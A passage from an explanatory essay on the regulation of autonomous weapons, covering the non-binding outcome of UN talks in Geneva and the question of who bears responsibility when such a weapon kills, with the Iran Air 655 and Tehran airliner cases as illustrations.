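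The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that, in a General Assembly committee in October, had called for negotiations. Unlike that committee, the Geneva talks do not decide by vote, so this majority could not settle the matter there.

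The outcome creates no new duty for a commander who sets up an automatic gun this winter, though the existing law of war and national policy still apply. A later treaty might add little where it is needed most, because the states that opposed binding rules include some of the main makers and users of these weapons and could decline to join. But even a non-binding text could influence what buyers ask for. For example, a country choosing between two guns might prefer the one that lets a commander limit the number of engagements.

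### Who answers for the result?

The December draft states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots went further, telling delegates that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is persuasive for personal blame, because it seems unfair to punish somebody for a result they could neither foresee nor prevent. It is too strong if it covers every kind of responsibility, because a state can compensate people for what its weapons do even if no individual deserves blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability and without having punished the ship's captain for shooting it down.

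The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave a gap in personal responsibility, because the programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The gap is narrower for a gun with fixed criteria than for a system that learns, since a commander can read the criteria and foresee most of what the gun will do. It is widest for the filter, where the engineer who chose the setting, the technician who changed it and the commander who never asked about it can each plausibly blame the others.

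In practice, people tend to blame whoever stood closest to the system. Longo calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and protects the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. An operator who approved a shot in three seconds is very vulnerable to blame, because the log records the operator's name but may not record who decided that three seconds was enough.

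After the airliner was shot down near Tehran, an Iranian court convicted ten military personnel and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile unit, who had fired without clearance. He shared the blame with senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack. Closing it would have kept the airliner on the ground, so no missile crew would have had to identify it.
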